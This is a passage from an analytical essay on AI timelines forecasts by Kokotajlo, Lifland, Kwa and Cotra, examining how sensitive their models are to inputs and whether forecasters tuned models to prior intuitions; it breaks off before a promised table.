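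Kokotajlo had the same problem with his own inputs. Switching to a plain exponential and changing nothing else delayed his forecast for an Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. But he doubted that the other inputs should stay fixed, because a different curve changes what a long horizon means and therefore which horizon an Automated Coder needs. He also noted that the forecast would be 2030 if he used an exponential with a four-month doubling time, the pace seen since companies scaled up reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. He expected that pace to slow, because reinforcement learning would soon take up most of the training compute and could not keep growing so fast.

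Many people who reject superexponential growth would also lower the requirement, so varying the growth assumption alone exaggerates how much informed people's dates would differ. The forecasters also have two poorly measured inputs that they could adjust to reach a given date. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons and added other ways to set the requirement.

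Most of the 33 inputs matter much less. The AI Futures Project put the five most influential inputs on the front page of its website, and some of those mainly affect what happens after the Automated Coder. The date depends on fewer judgments than the model's size suggests, as with Cotra's six anchors.

### Kwa's model

Kokotajlo had written that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extend than time horizons, if only the data existed. Kwa's model dispenses with time horizons and works directly with the share of AI research that AI can do. He spent about 15 hours on it. Its two equations, with some letters changed, are

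dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^p × C^q × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (H ÷ (C × S))^v).

S is software efficiency, C is compute, and C × S is effective compute. L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People again concentrate on the remaining tasks, so each gets 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much labor, or 100 times as much once AI has automated 99% of tasks. The exponents p and q set how much research gains from more labor and more compute, and β sets how quickly software gets harder to improve. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research, and v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows.

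| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth in software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Diminishing returns to software research, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labor's share of the returns, p ÷ (p + q) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, p + q | 0.8 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
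| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

Kwa drew random values from these ranges, and the median date for 99% automation of AI research was in 2032. The date depended most on β and 1/v. Labor's share matters little because automation and new data centers make both labor and compute grow quickly.

A reader can nearly reproduce the simulated date of 99% automation with a calculator. If AI does 37.5% of the research at the start of 2026, the ratio of automated to remaining work is 0.6. At 99%, the ratio is 99, or 165 times higher. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of its range, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches that level in 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. The simulations give a slightly later date because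 software gets harder to improve and compute growth slows after 2029. The same calculation gives the end of 2028 with 1/v at 1.5, and spring 2034 with 1/v at 4.2.

Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that delay the date: progress never becomes superexponential, AI never automates quite all of the research, and extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. One simplification makes the date earlier, because a shortage of either labor or compute slows research somewhat less in Kwa's model than in the AI Futures Model.

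### How much the agreement is worth

Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". He also wrote that any reasonable timelines model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

The comparison does support the narrower claim that a reader who distrusts the argument about infinite horizons can still accept a date in the early 2030s. Kwa left out superexponential growth, research taste and the possibility of complete automation, and still got a date in that range.

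But Kwa described his inputs as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". He modeled his compute forecast after 2030 on the one in the AI Futures Model. An error in shared inputs would push both models' dates the same way, so the models would still agree. The comparison therefore tests the equations but provides almost no evidence about whether the inputs are right.

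His inputs also make late dates more likely than his conclusion implies. He wrote that dates after 2036 would need both slow automation and strongly diminishing returns. But in his sensitivity analysis, the forecast reaches 2036 once 1/v passes 3.6, with the other inputs drawn from their usual ranges. His range for 1/v extends to 4.2, and if it peaks in the middle, about a tenth of the probability lies above 3.6. His colleague David Rein preferred a range of 2.1 to 4.2, which would put more of the probability above 3.6.

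Other choices, such as the automation threshold, are not on the list of inputs. Kwa had to pick a threshold because his curve never reaches 100%. The calculator method puts 95% automation in late 2029, 99% in the autumn of 2031 and 99.9% in the spring of 2034. A company where people still do 5% of the research might already be past the point that readers care about, or might stay at 95% for years.

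The S-shaped curve also implies that once most tasks are automated, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks. Kwa found this intuitive, and it may be right. But if the last tasks are harder, and going from 90% to 99% automation takes twice as many orders of magnitude of effective compute, the predicted date is more than two and a half years later. One reader who experimented with the model found that adding economic bottlenecks delayed the predicted date by perhaps two years, while the shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute seemed to determine much of the result. Kwa agreed that the shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

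Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa granted that he was less certain overall than his model implied, but argued that even rough estimates of uplift count against very late dates. If AI could do at most 20% of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the ratio of automated to remaining work rose at least 2.4-fold in that year. At that pace, the ratio reaches 99, meaning 99% automation, in late 2031.

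That argument needs more precise figures than anyone had. An automated share of 20% corresponds to an uplift of 1.25. If the true uplift at the start of 2025 was 1.4, the share was about 29% and the same calculation gives mid-2038; if it was 1.1, the share was about 9% and the result is late 2028. Lifland was skeptical that measuring uplift would narrow the range of dates much, though he and Kwa agreed that such measurements might become a better basis for forecasts than time horizons by the end of 2026.

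In July, Kwa (2026) estimated how much AI coding tools speed up a researcher, using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and everything else stayed the same, a standard economic formula gives a speedup of the square root of eight, or 2.8. Kwa settled on about 2.5 because AI probably helps less with the code that matters most. If AI also writes code 1.8 times as long for the same job, as an earlier METR experiment loosely suggests, the estimate falls to around two. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

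The February model's central values imply that AI was doing about half of AI research by mid-2026, which gives an uplift of about 2. An uplift of 2.5 would mean AI was doing 60%, and would bring the date forward by about half a year. But the July figure is how much faster each researcher works, whereas the model's uplift counts additional researchers working in parallel. Under the AI Futures Model's square-root rule, making everyone 2.5 times faster is equivalent to having about six times as many researchers. That would raise AI's share of the research to 84% and bring the date forward by about two years. The choice of conversion therefore affects the date more than the difference between an uplift of 2 and one of 2.5.

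Kwa would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026. He thought this was probably not feasible, because the model is mainly about the effects of automation and there was very little automation before 2025.

### What each kind of model hides

A detailed model gives critics more to examine. Outsiders could find the April model's mistakes because the forecasters had published its equations and code. The breakdown of the five-year delay lets readers accept some changes and reject others, and the website lets users switch off several parts of the new model.

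Readers have to understand a detailed model before they can criticize it. Kwa, who works on these questions professionally, found the AI Futures Model very complex and said he had a decent understanding only after about an hour with two of the people who built it. Some of the model's assumptions also aren't inputs, so a reader could check all 33 inputs and still miss them. For example, to relate horizons to effective compute, the forecasters had treated the current pace of progress as if AI gave researchers no help. As AI began to help noticeably, this would have made the Automated Coder arrive too early in the simulation. The AI Futures Project reported and fixed the problem in August 2026.

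More inputs also make tuning harder to detect. Ten small changes that each move the forecast date by three months can add up to two and a half years, and each change could be defensible. To move Kwa's date that far, a modeler would have to change the equations or make a large change to β or 1/v, the two inputs critics would examine first.

Changing the equations is easier than it sounds, because a simple model has many assumptions built into their form. Kwa's model has no input for research taste or for the difficulty of the last few tasks, so its sensitivity analysis can't show how either would affect the date. Using eight inputs instead of 33 made his assumptions easier to find but didn't reduce how much he had to assume.

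Detailed and simple models are most useful as checks on each other. Someone judging a detailed forecast can try to reproduce its date with a few inputs, then add the other parts back one at a time. Parts that barely move the date need little scrutiny, however elaborate they are. In the AI Futures Model, the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last needs the most scrutiny, because it can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder by two decades and has very little data behind it.

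## Finding out whether the date came before the model

To judge whether a model was tuned to its builder's intuition, we need to know what the builder believed before running it. Most of the evidence comes from the builders themselves, in forecasts they published at the time, later recollections, and notes on how they adjusted a result. Rerunning a model with new inputs or rebuilding it in a simpler form shows how much its date depends on judgment, but not what the builder believed beforehand.

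A modeler's claim that the model came before the date is weak evidence, because someone who tuned a model without noticing would usually say the same. Suppose 95% of modelers who didn't tune their models would say that the model shaped their beliefs, as would 80% of those who tuned unknowingly. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so the claim should move a reader from 50% to only 54% confidence that the modeler didn't tune. Hobbhahn's statement that he listed his disagreements with Cotra before rerunning her model is this kind of evidence. Forecasts published before the model existed are better evidence, since nobody can change them afterward. Admissions that count against the modeler are also better evidence, because the modeler has little reason to invent them.

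People can be wrong about what they believe now, so their memories of what they believed five years ago deserve even less trust. One forecaster, commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a revision of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After working through his numbers, he found he was close to Lifland on both main milestones, and admitted his views weren't "that stable on reflection".

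### Kokotajlo and Cotra's spreadsheet

On December 20, 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had attacked Cotra's anchors four years earlier, published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He argued that Open Philanthropy had used invalid reasoning to reach a date about thirty years away and had let that date control funding, and he asked people with inside knowledge to correct him. In the discussion, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo, who expected AI much sooner, saw his own work as building on Cotra's. Kokotajlo confirmed this and recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030.

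Yudkowsky replied by asking why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, the modeler doesn't admit that "the intuition comes first" and that he then looks for inputs he likes. Kokotajlo didn't think it had happened in that order. He thought playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he found it hard to say exactly what caused what. But he agreed that people have a strong general tendency to fit models to their intuitions. He wrote that a model helped him articulate and refine his intuitions and sometimes changed them, but that "the intuitions still play a central role". He promised to emphasize this more in future releases.

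Dated records roughly fit his recollection. The AI Futures Project's history of its forecasters' medians puts Kokotajlo's at about 2050 in early 2020 and at 2030 by that November. Cotra posted her draft in September. So he didn't settle on 2030 years earlier and then look for a model that supported it. But GPT-3 came out in June 2020 and could have changed his intuitions and his inputs at the same time. The two medians are also for different events. The AI Futures Project inferred the earlier one from his 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, while the later one was for a "point of no return", which could come before human-level AI.

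Building a spreadsheet can change a forecaster's mind without any new data, by showing her that her beliefs are inconsistent. Imagine a forecaster in 2020 who expects advanced AI in 2050, thinks it would take 10³³ FLOP with current methods, and expects effective compute to grow fivefold a year. The largest training run so far used 10²³ FLOP, so closing the gap would take 10 ÷ log₁₀(5), or about 14 years, which implies 2034. She has to give up one of the three beliefs. If she accepts 2034, she has updated on the model. If she instead lowers her growth estimate to 2.2-fold a year to keep 2050, she has tuned the model to her prior. A reader who sees only the finished spreadsheet can't tell whether she changed her date or adjusted an input to keep it.

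Yudkowsky has a point even if Kokotajlo remembers the order correctly, since the twenty years between Kokotajlo's date and Cotra's come entirely from the inputs. Kokotajlo had once praised the model for assuming almost nothing. He wrote that someone who thought data was the real obstacle could simply enter a higher requirement, and that everyone should derive their timelines from some variation on the model. But equations that assume so little can't determine much about the date. He mainly disagreed with Cotra in thinking that the requirement should be much lower and might fall faster than she projected, and he had to supply those judgments himself.

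Another reader defended the approach by comparing it to the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations the galaxy contains. The reader's point was that an equation can be right even if bad inputs make its answer wrong. This is a fair defense of Cotra's arithmetic, but it implies that most of the information in the date has to come from outside the arithmetic.

### What Cotra, Karnofsky and Davidson expected beforehand

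Cotra does not appear to have published a median date before she began work on her report in about May 2019. The closest evidence is her remark that she started out leaning toward long horizons, which would have implied a later date than the one she reached. In an August 2022 update, she wrote that the report's probabilities had been "roughly close" to her overall view in 2020, but that this view had fluctuated so much that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. The match doesn't show whether her view or the model came first, but if her view was that unstable, she had no precise date to tune the model toward.

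Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, did publish a forecast beforehand. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He said this view was important to how highly the foundation planned to prioritize AI risks. It came from many undocumented conversations, especially with three AI researchers who were his friends, and he warned against relying too heavily on their thinking. He gave much less weight to expert surveys and to forecasts of when computers would match the brain's processing power.

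Cotra's report later gave about a 15% chance by 2036, a year she chose as a check on Karnofsky's claim. Their agreement is poor evidence that the foundation had already made up its mind and that its employee confirmed it, because any result of 10% or more would have agreed with him. Karnofsky didn't give a median in 2016, so we can't tell from his later views how far the reports moved him. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, written after Cotra's report, he still put the chance at "more than" 10%. By then he also put the chance by 2060 at about 50%, a later median than Cotra's.

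Open Philanthropy's reports also disagreed. One commenter in the *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* discussion, who had some inside knowledge of the foundation, recalled that only Cotra's report gave a median about thirty years away. Another report, on semi-informative priors, gave a significantly later date, and Davidson's gave a significantly earlier one. If the foundation was trying to steer its researchers toward a single date, it didn't succeed. The commenter also remembered a staff member who refused to share an opinion with researchers the foundation funded, so that they wouldn't adapt their views to it.

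Yudkowsky complained less about Cotra than about the organization that selected and rewarded people with certain opinions. On this account, if a foundation hires people who already find its date plausible, their results will cluster around that date even if they all build their models in good faith and nobody adjusts an input. Their honest testimony can't rule this out. A better test would be to compare their forecasts with those of equally qualified people whom the foundation turned down, but outsiders seldom know who those people are.

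Davidson doesn't appear to have published a date of his own before he built his model either. His report came out in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT had made early dates more respectable, but he was working on a mechanism that brings the date forward before then. In her 2022 update, published before ChatGPT, Cotra thanked him for research on how rising investment speeds up progress, though this doesn't tell us what date he expected.

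The public record may omit some early beliefs. One participant in the 2025 discussion recalled a private 2018 talk by people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that publicity would draw others into AI without convincing them that it was dangerous.

### When a model moves its author

Kokotajlo and Lifland have left a longer record of their forecasts than most. The table gives their medians for AGI, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some early entries are approximate or refer to a slightly different milestone.

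| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Lifland's stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | n/a | n/a |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | n/a | n/a |
| November 2020 | 2030 | n/a | n/a |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | n/a |
| July 2022 | n/a | 2050 | AI beat his forecasts on two benchmarks |
| December 2022 | 2027 | n/a | n/a |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Forgotten, probably faster progress than expected |
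| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Partly the company of people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Early versions of the timelines model, and high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The published model's results |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the AI Futures Model |
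| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | n/a |

Lifland's entries from December 2024 onward are the clearest example of a builder changing his forecast in response to his model. Early versions of the timelines model gave sooner dates than he expected, and he moved his own date from 2035 to 2032. The two published versions then gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he moved his date to 2031. When critics found errors that had made the model's dates too early, he moved it later again. He adjusted his date in the same direction as the model's each time, but never by the full amount. If he had tuned the April model to his own beliefs, it should have given a date in the early 2030s.

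Lifland could still have been influenced by his colleague Kokotajlo, who had expected AGI in 2027 since December 2022. Lifland partly attributes his own revision in mid-2024 to spending time around people with shorter timelines, and the inputs he chose over the following months may reflect what he heard from them. That would not necessarily be a mistake, since they may have had good arguments, but it would make the model's early date less independent of Kokotajlo's.

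The date did come first for the *AI 2027* scenario, as distinct from the model published with it. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. They started in early 2024, more than a year before METR published the time horizons that the model extended. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland said the timelines forecast was mainly an explanation of the group's reasoning.

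Kokotajlo did have reasons for 2027. According to Lifland, he thought in 2024 that AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks, and that companies had barely begun training them for those. He also couldn't find a benchmark on which AIs, if the trend continued, would take until after 2027 to reach the maximum score. Readers can argue with these reasons directly, but they shouldn't treat the scenario's date as a result of the model.

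Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 is harder to classify. He said his main reason was the benchmarks-and-gaps argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing, but added that it probably convinced him because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown", meaning the disappointing gains from making training runs bigger. By his account, events changed his intuitions, his intuitions made him receptive to a model, and the model led him to change his date, so the revision had no single cause.

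In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla project found that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little data, so the same computation could produce a better AI. Cotra followed her model and counted this as a reason to expect advanced AI later, because it meant that a brain-sized AI would need more training data than she had thought. One of her readers thought it could only be a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, and objected that nobody should put so much weight on one uncertain estimate of size. Cotra's response is good evidence that she wasn't just consulting her intuitions, but the reader may well have been right.

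A model can change its author's mind without being a good model. Two participants in the 2025 discussion disagreed about how much a crude argument should change anyone's views. One thought a person with unformed views could reasonably change them a lot in response to even a wild argument, provided it had some connection to reality. The other compared a crazy model to a single unlikely hypothesis worked out in detail, which should hardly change the overall estimate. They came close to agreeing once they clarified their terms, because the first did not think biological anchors were crazy in the second's sense.

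### When an author overrides the model

When the AI Futures Project announced its new model in December 2025, it said that only some of the inputs were based on data and the rest were "intuitive guesses". Lifland and Kokotajlo each published the date the model gave with his own inputs, and then his all-things-considered forecast.

Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90% date from 2062 to 2085. He now thought his own April forecast for a superhuman coder was more accurate than the April model's earlier date, so he again allowed for undiscovered mistakes, though by less than before because the group had tested the new model better. For AGI, he instead chose a date about a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, and he expected both to speed up the later stages.

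With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gave 2029 for the Automated Coder. He said this clashed with his intuition that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two, but he thought his intuitions were probably wrong and was "mostly just going with what the model says". He then moved the date to 2030 out of caution, although his intuitions favored an earlier one.

If Kokotajlo had tuned the model to his intuitions, he wouldn't have expected its result to differ from them, so the difference is stronger evidence against tuning than his later denial to Yudkowsky. But the difference was small. *AI 2027* has AIs close to fully automating coding in early 2027. A delay of a year or two would move this to 2028 or 2029, and the model gave 2029. Kokotajlo also wrote that he couldn't believe the milestone was more than five years away, which would put it no later than the end of 2030. The model's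 date and his adjusted date both fall within that limit. His intuitions could already have affected the result through the inputs before he compared the two.

Readers can undo an open override, so anyone who thinks Kokotajlo was too cautious can subtract the year he added. The overrides have also changed over time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which concedes that unconscious bias may have affected the inputs, Kokotajlo moved the model's date for the Automated Coder only a month earlier. Lifland again moved his date later. A third forecaster on the team thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

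### When an author resets the inputs

In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that her observations and further thinking since 2020 amounted to a likelihood ratio of about three in favor of transformative AI by 2036.

She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the top two had little to do with new measurements. She had decided to count AI as transformative once it could automate most AI research, rather than nearly everything that remote workers do. She had also concluded that the first transformative AI might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. She said she had seen little evidence in those two years that training a model to learn that efficiently would take less compute than she had thought.

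Other reasons were more factual. AI had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting that error alone moves the date more than two years earlier at the fastest growth in her 2020 model, but she listed it last among her reasons for an earlier date.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten cited Cotra's update as evidence of how much freedom she had. The update contained about five changes that shortened her timelines, none of which was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. The commenter couldn't show that social pressure had caused any of them. The update supports the claim that Cotra had freedom, but it is weaker evidence of tuning, because she explained each change and also listed some that lengthened her timelines.

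Cotra described pressures in both directions. A big revision would make people doubt that her earlier view had been reasonable, which gave her a reason to change her forecast too slowly. But most of her friends felt that AI was coming soon, and for two years critics had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. Earlier dates also made her own career choices look better. Admitting these pressures was against her interest, so her account is more credible than a claim of neutrality would have been, but she didn't know how to correct for them.

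Cotra's new probabilities look more like direct judgments than results from rerunning the model. They implied a 10% chance by 2026, 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, so the chance per year would fall by about half after 2026 and then more than double after 2030. When a reader called this pattern strange, Cotra agreed that the 2026 figure seemed a bit high, but said such intuitions were "likely to change quickly from day to day".

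Her more recent forecasts are about particular abilities. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and 5% that it would outdo top human experts. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She returned to her other predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), after deciding that AI had disproved her forecast that it couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. On a closer look, she found that case more ambiguous. She didn't need her 2020 model for any of this, and she was again revising toward faster progress.

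The April 2026 revision of the AI Futures Model shows how to separate measurement from impression when an author changes two inputs at once. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. (In December he had given it as 2030.) He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and he cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one.

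METR's measurements support the new doubling time. A new version of its tests showed a faster trend, and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast pace seen since 2024. In December, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but wrote that he would expect AI sooner if horizons kept growing at the current pace. They did, and he moved his date earlier, as he had said he would. Judgment still had some influence, since Lifland chose a doubling time of 4.5 months from the same measurements.

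Kokotajlo cut the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had no measurement showing that three years was too long or that one year was right, and in December he had wondered whether a month might be enough or whether it would take a hundred years. It can be sensible to let one AI change this input. If Opus 4.6 did more useful work than he expected from an AI with its measured horizon, an Automated Coder may also need a shorter horizon than he had assumed. But he doesn't say in the update what he had expected such an AI to do, so readers can't check whether Opus 4.6 did more. Opus 4.6 also contributed to the faster doubling time, so it brought the date forward in two ways.

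A rough calculation gives the size of each effect, assuming, as before, that the best AI had a half-hour horizon at the start of 2026 and that each doubling is 8% easier than the last.

| Current doubling time | Three years of work required | One year of work required |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | November 2029 | August 2029 |
| 4 months | October 2028 | August 2028 |

The calculation reproduces Kokotajlo's old and new medians fairly closely. The faster doubling time accounts for about 13 of the 15 months between them, and the lower requirement for only two. If every doubling were equally hard, the lower requirement would shift the median by about six months and the faster doubling time would shift it by twenty. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 even though he reported no change to his own requirement. A reader who accepts METR's measurements but not Kokotajlo's impression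 of Opus 4.6 can therefore restore the three-year requirement and still accept most of the revision.

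## Judging agreement between methods run by the same people

In August 2026, four months after Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their time-horizon inputs, the AI Futures Project estimated the arrival of the Automated Coder in three ways. The three dates were close together, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his forecast. Agreement between separate estimates is normally good evidence, but it is much weaker if the estimates share a source of error, as when two surveyors measure a field with the same faulty tape.

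### Three ways to set one requirement

All three methods estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The original method extends the trend in time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added one method that uses coding uplift (how much AI speeds up coding) and another that uses the leading AI company's revenue.

| Method | Data behind the trend | What each forecaster had to guess |
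|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's tests of AIs on tasks of different lengths | Current doubling time, the horizon required, how much easier each doubling gets |
| Coding uplift | Staff surveys and experiments with developers | Uplift today and how fast it is growing |
| Revenue | Sales of the leading AI company | Future growth in revenue, and revenue when an Automated Coder arrives |

The revenue method works like the time-horizon method, except that the forecaster picks a target level of revenue instead of a target horizon. The uplift method needs no target, because the AI Futures Model already calculates an uplift for every level of effective compute. The forecaster enters today's uplift and its growth rate, and the equations imply the point at which AI can do all the coding.

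The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow soon, so they used median growth rates of five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. If an Automated Coder arrives when revenue reaches 50 times today's level, the wait is 1.7 years at tenfold growth and 2.4 years at fivefold. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a company can sell more AI services without getting much closer to replacing its coders, and that competition could hold revenue down however capable AIs become.

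Each forecaster also chose how much weight to give each method. They all favored uplift, partly because they found it easier to estimate the uplift an Automated Coder would provide than the corresponding time horizon or revenue. They also expected growth in uplift to be closer to exponential than growth in time horizons, which makes the dispute over superexponential growth less important.

### Kokotajlo's uplift calculation

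The forecasters also published a simpler version of the uplift method that anyone can work out by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. If U is today's uplift, V is the uplift an Automated Coder provides and D is the doubling time, then

wait = D × log₂((V − 1) ÷ (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 required for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. These estimates put the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026.

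| One input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | February 2029 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 4 | September 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. METR (2026) ran an experiment with 57 open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% (an uplift of about 1.2) for developers who had taken part in an earlier study and 4% (about 1.04) for new recruits, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound.

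At the other end, Anthropic's staff reported an average productivity uplift of 4x from the company's model Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the meaning of this figure is unclear. On one reading, Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour. Kokotajlo also used a private estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labor, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and assumed that the figure for coding alone would be higher.

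His doubling time also started from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview being ahead of Anthropic's usual trend lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. The AI Futures Project argues that staff may exaggerate, but that the growth rate is still right unless they now exaggerate much more than before. That is reasonable if the surveys are comparable, but the 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a poll of 130 people.

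A broader survey gives slower growth. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers by what factor AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers were 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. Uplift minus one therefore doubled in about seven months, which would put the Automated Coder in February 2029. The same people expected only 2.5 by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of 20 months and an Automated Coder in late 2033. Kokotajlo had reasons not to use these figures, since many respondents were academics or worked outside AI companies, and value is different from coding speed. Still, the choice of survey can move his date by years.

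The required uplift is harder to check. One reader asked how any speedup could show that a company no longer needs programmers, since a speedup multiplies the work of people who still work there. Someone replied that AIs are gradually taking over more of the coding, so uplift is a fair proxy for how close they are to doing all of it. The reader still saw a large difference between an AI that implements a programmer's plan and one that builds what a manager asks for. The reader later suggested that the best coders might be sped up far more than 32-fold before managers could do without them.

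### Guessing the inputs without working out the dates

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods in the full model gave what he called "basically the same answer, independently". He said he had only guessed the inputs, without doing the math in his head, and that the group had calculated the dates afterward. He took the agreement as some reason for more confidence and made his final forecast slightly narrower than the model's.

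The AI Futures Project added a note that the forecasters might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing inputs. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing them, except that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs.

Admitting the exception makes deliberate tuning less likely, but not looking at the results is a weak safeguard when they are so easy to anticipate. Going from 2 to 20 takes a little over three doublings, which is less than two years at five months per doubling. Someone who has worked with such trends for years would have a rough idea of the date without calculating anything. Kokotajlo also knew which date would count as agreement, because the AI Futures Project had published his time-horizon forecast of mid-2028 in April.

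Lifland's early look at the results may have had no effect on his inputs, but it could have affected both his and Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months instead of the surveys' 3.5 partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense that uplift was growing more slowly. The AI Futures Project doesn't say whether Lifland formed that opinion before or after seeing the results. In the simple model, the longer doubling time delays the Automated Coder by six months.

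### What the three methods have in common

The time-horizon, uplift and revenue data come from different places, which is a strength, but the rest of the calculation is largely the same. Each method estimates only how much effective compute is required. The AI Futures Model then calculates when that compute will be available, using the same forecasts of chips and hiring and the same equations for how AI speeds up research. Kokotajlo's combined model date was about December 2027, a wait of 16 months. If effective compute grew a third more slowly than the model assumed, every method would give a wait of roughly 24 months, and the three dates would still agree.

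Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, warned that the model's forecasts of such inputs were rough and that nobody had updated them since December. He also mentioned a rumor that companies had unusually large gains available from the first stage of training, which might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. Such a burst would probably improve time horizons, coding uplift and revenue together, so a forecaster who extended all three trends would make the same mistake in each.

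Even the simple uplift model depends partly on the full one. Kokotajlo set the required uplift at 20 by starting from the AI Futures Model's median of 32 and lowering it, because that model does not account for the possibility of using AIs on coding tasks where they are less efficient than people. An error in how the full model represents automation could therefore affect the simple model too.

Kokotajlo cited one more method that gave a similar date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario has coding automation arriving 1.75 years after April 2025. At 75% of that pace it would take 2.3 years, so the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The measured pace is new information,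 but the scenario's date was close to Kokotajlo's own median when the group started writing, and the method still uses the group's assumption about how far AI must advance before it can automate coding.

Changing the forecaster moved the date much more than changing the method. These are the three authors' all-things-considered forecasts for the Automated Coder in August, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

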